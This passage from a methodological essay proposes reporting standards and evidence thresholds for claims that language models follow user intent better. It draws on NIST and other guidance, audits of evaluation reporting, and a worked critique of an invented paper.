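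Government guidance concentrates on automated tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces a draft of voluntary practices, published in January 2026, for choosing benchmarks, running them, and reporting the results. A separate NIST document, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 models to demonstrate a more precise way of calculating the uncertainty in benchmark scores.

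In July, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, built on the NIST draft. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, state what the definition leaves out, and check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automating scoring can push evaluators toward qualities that are easy for machines to score. This is a danger for claims about intent, because a program can count the words in a shortened email much more easily than it can tell whether the email still does its job. But the document excludes tests of how models tend to behave, as opposed to what they can do, and following intent depends largely on how a model tends to behave.

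### Whether authors follow them

Papers that report human evaluations leave out most of what a reader would need. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025, in which people judged long pieces of generated text, for 20 details. The median paper reported seven, although the researchers expected about 15 or 16 to apply to most studies. Nearly all the papers named the qualities judged, and 85% gave the number of samples, but only 9% reported statistical measures, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size. Reporting is probably worse than these figures suggest, because a paper got credit for any mention of a detail, however vague.

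Checklists don't seem to have improved reporting much. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved steadily until 2021 and more slowly after ACL introduced its checklist in 2022. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement. It may still have helped, since NeurIPS had introduced a similar one the year before and some authors may have changed their habits early. Authors also reported less about tasks that evaluated models, such as those that produce win rates, than about tasks that created datasets.

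One likely reason is that authors fill in the checklists themselves and, as Mei and colleagues point out, reviewers rarely check the answers. Even careful work can contain mistakes that no checklist would catch. For example, there is a harmless slip in the paragraph Mei and colleagues wrote about their own study as a template for other authors. It gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, but their methods section gives 81%.

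Medical journals apply more pressure. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), many now require authors to follow a reporting guideline, and one guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, is specifically for language models. Both audits cover papers published before the 2026 checklists for judge models, so they can't show whether anyone follows those checklists.

### What a paper should report

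A standard for intent-following claims needs eleven items. The middle column of the table gives the minimum for any paper, however modest its claim. The right-hand column lists what authors should add before claiming without qualification that a model or method follows user intent better.

| Item | Every paper | A strong claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whose intent it was, and how the researchers knew it | Judgments or results from the people who wrote the prompts |
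| Prompts | Their source, the rule for selecting them, and any overlap with training data | A random sample of the requests the claim covers, with results for each main type |
| Baseline | Its version, prompt and settings, and how many settings the authors tried for each model | Equal tuning effort for both models |
| Training runs | How many there were, and how the authors chose the one they report | At least five runs of each method, if the claim is about a method |
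| Raters and judges | Who or what judged, the exact question, and a judge model's agreement with people on some of the paper's own comparisons | The judge's error rates on these models, and repeat judgments from the same raters |
| Uncertainty | The rule for ties, and a 95% interval that allows for repeated prompts and raters | A sample size fixed in advance |
| Length and style | The average length of both models' responses, and the win rate among pairs of similar length | A control model trained only to write responses as long as the new model's |
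| Probes | Every probe the authors ran, including those that showed no gain | Probes of stated and unstated requirements, registered before the authors see any results |
| Regressions | Everything that got worse | Tests for the most likely kinds of harm, chosen in advance |
| Examples | The rule for choosing them, and the number of candidates | A random sample with wins and losses in proportion |
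| Outputs | Responses and verdicts for at least a public set of prompts | The code, the raters' instructions and screens, and anonymous rater IDs |

A paper must say whose intent it measured, because a 60% win rate looks the same whether strangers or the users themselves judged the outputs. It should also say whether its definition of intent includes accuracy and avoiding harm, which can conflict with doing what the user typed. Finally, it should report where the prompts came from, because the mix of tasks can determine which model wins.

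Every paper should report how its baseline was tuned, because a poorly tuned baseline can account for much of a gain. Adding a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt removed two fifths of InstructGPT's lead, and several variants of DPO lost their advantage once researchers tuned DPO too.

Training involves chance too. A random seed sets the order of the training data and other arbitrary choices, so two runs of the same method produce different models. Suppose the win rates of such models have a standard deviation of 3 points. One run could land 6 points from the method's average, and comparing more responses from that one model wouldn't help. The 95% interval for the average would extend about 7 points either way with three runs, 4 with five, and 2 with ten, so five is a reasonable number to ask for. A claim about one particular model doesn't need repeated runs.

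Readers need details about the raters because some raters have a stake in the result. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 13% of the papers that described their annotators had used their own authors. For a judge model, agreement on a public benchmark isn't enough, because the judge's errors may favor one of the two models the paper compares. Repeat judgments show how consistent the raters are.

Confidence intervals have to account for repeated prompts and raters, or they will be too narrow. Response length needs its own item in the standard because models trained only to reach a target length have won comparisons nearly as often as models trained with RLHF.

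Authors have to list every probe they ran because some will show a gain by luck. If two models are equally good and each probe has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a significant improvement, the chance that at least one of 20 independent probes does so is

$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 40\%$$

Choosing the probes in advance prevents authors from reporting only those that happened to give good results. Shimorina and Belz designed their datasheet so that researchers can also submit it as a preregistration, a public record of a study's plan. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that most of the datasheet can be completed before the study begins. Papers should report regressions alongside gains, since a user who needs accurate arithmetic won't benefit from a model that has become friendlier but worse at arithmetic.

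Printed examples influence readers more than their number justifies, so authors should at least say how they chose them. Shimorina and Belz's datasheet lists ways of selecting outputs for human evaluation, and the same list would work equally well for printed examples. It separates random selection by a script from selection by hand, and doesn't count taking every tenth output as random.

Released outputs and code let outsiders find mistakes that no description would reveal. *With a Little Help from the Authors* repeated a study of a program that flags missing content in translations. The original authors had documented their work well, but the software for collecting judgments no longer ran, and the repeat was possible only because they had kept a working copy. The repeat also found that the published analysis script dropped some judgments whenever a sentence had more than one flagged passage,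 a bug that affected less than 4% of the data. The change of evaluators made a much larger difference. The original evaluators confirmed 36.3% of the flagged omissions, and the new ones confirmed 14.2%. If the original authors had released only a description, it would have been hard to rule out the software as the cause.

### Which evidence is enough for which claim

The right evidence depends on the wording of the claim, and a small change in wording can require a completely different study.

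| Claim | Sufficient evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "A judge model prefers it" | Verdicts in both orders, with the reversal rate and an interval above 50% | A win rate from one order |
| "Raters prefer it" | A blind comparison by people, with an interval above 50% | A judge model's win rate |
| "It obeys stated constraints more often" | Checks on kinds of constraint absent from training, with no fall in the quality of the content | A higher score on constraints the developers trained on |
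| "It infers unstated wishes better" | More passes when the prompt leaves out a requirement that most people would expect, with scores for the explicit version too | A higher overall preference |
| "It serves users' purposes better" | Better results for users randomly assigned to the new model, with no serious regressions | Satisfaction recorded before users have used the response |
| "The training method is better" | The evidence for one of the claims above, from several runs of equally tuned methods | One successful run |

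Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others, because a model can obey constraints more often while becoming less useful, as Tulu did when its developers rewarded it only for meeting constraints.

The claim about users' purposes requires by far the largest study. In the client email example, if 60% of clients return the form by Friday with the old model and 65% with the new one, a randomized trial needs about 1,470 users of each model to have 80% power to detect this difference. Researchers who can't run a study that large can still make one of the other claims.

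### The standard applied to an invented paper

Suppose a paper titled "Better Following of User Intent" compares a new model with its predecessor. A judge model gives the new model a 60% win rate. In 500 independent comparisons, human raters prefer it 53% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.6% to 57.4%. The new model passes 80% of constraint checks, up from 72%, and its score on a probe of unstated requirements is unchanged.

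The raters' interval includes 50%, so the study doesn't show that people prefer the new model. It doesn't rule out a preference either, because a study of this size has only about a 27% chance of detecting a true win rate of 53%.

The judge's 60% lies above the raters' whole interval, most likely because the judge overrates the new model. But random mistakes by the raters could also have lowered their figure. At the 20% error rate suggested by the small retest of chatbot users, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 56%, which is inside the interval. Having the raters repeat some of their comparisons could test this. Without that test, the 60% measures only the judge's preferences.

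Combining the two sources still wouldn't support the claim. Suppose the judge also compared 5,000 other pairs and preferred the new model in 60% of the pairs in each set, and its verdicts correlated 0.5 with the raters'. The corrected estimate would still be 53%, with an interval from about 49% to 57%.

The gain on constraints is the paper's best result, provided the test was large enough. If the two models answered separate sets of 300 prompts, the margin of error on the 8-point gain would be just under 7 points. With 200 prompts each, it would be just over 8, and the gain could be due to chance. Giving both models the same prompts usually narrows the margin. The test also needs to include kinds of constraint that the developers didn't train on, and the authors need to confirm that the content of the responses hasn't gotten worse.

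A claim that performance is "unchanged" also needs a margin of error. If both models pass 58% of separate sets of 200 scenarios, the true difference could be nearly 10 points in either direction. A paper with these results can report that it found no improvement, but it can't rule one out.

If the constraint result holds up, the abstract may claim this:

> The new model met constraints stated in the prompt in 80% of checks, compared with 72% for its predecessor. A judge model preferred the new model's responses in 60% of comparisons. Human raters preferred them in 53% (95% interval 48.6% to 57.4%), which does not establish a preference. We found no improvement in meeting requirements that users left unstated.

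The title should refer to stated constraints instead of user intent. If the authors trained the model only once, they should credit the gain to that model and not to their training method.

If the authors still want to show that raters prefer the new model, and the true win rate is 53%, they need about 2,200 comparisons. They should start a new study with that number fixed in advance. If they kept adding comparisons to the old study until the confidence interval was entirely above 50%, they would find a preference between equally good models much more than 5% of the time. They might reasonably decide instead that a 53% win rate is too close to 50% to matter to users.

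### Objections

Small research groups may not be able to do all this. Shimorina and Belz (2022), describing researchers' first experience with the datasheet, called the overhead of completing it "substantial". Mei and colleagues accept that teams releasing new versions quickly may reasonably put speed ahead of thorough reporting, but ask them to disclose what they left out. But most of the minimum items only require authors to write down decisions they have already made, and Mei and colleagues fit most of the essential details of their own study into one paragraph.

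Human labels and repeated training cost more. At about 80 cents of rater time per judgment, the invented paper's 500 comparisons would cost $400, and 2,200 would cost about $1,760. Five training runs of a large model may be far beyond a university group's budget. Such a group could train a small model five times and the large one once, and report how many runs each had. Reviewers should demand the right-hand column only when the claim is strong. Demanding it from every paper would be unfair, because almost no one but large companies would be able to publish.

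Private data is a harder problem because the best evidence of what users want comes from real requests, which contain names, medical details and other people's emails. Removing the names often isn't enough, since a description of a dispute can identify the people in it. Keeping test prompts secret helps protect privacy, and NAAIMES notes that it also lowers the risk that developers train on them.

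Authors can still describe private prompts by type and length, and release every response and verdict for a second, public set of prompts. If the two sets give similar results, readers have some reason to trust the private results. An outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement can check more. If none of this is possible, the paper should say that nobody outside the company can verify the result. Details about raters need similar care, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting standards shouldn't pressure authors to collect sensitive personal data they don't need.

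The last objection is that authors will try to meet the standard without improving their evidence. Kunilovskaya and colleagues score each annotation task by the share of relevant details that its authors report. The score is useful for tracking trends across a field but a poor target for a single paper, because a team could fully describe a badly designed study and score 100%. The eleven items therefore shouldn't add up to a grade. Authors could also preregister a probe they already know their model will pass, or train on the kinds of constraint reviewers usually expect, as developers probably did with IFEval.

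Changing the probes regularly and checking some of the answers would make gaming harder. If a tenth of a paper's figures are wrong, a reviewer who recalculates ten of them at random from the released data has about a 65% chance of finding at least one error. Results from users are probably the hardest evidence to game, because more clients have to return the form. Even then, a developer could measure several outcomes and report only the one that improved, so whoever runs a user trial needs to name the main outcome before it starts.
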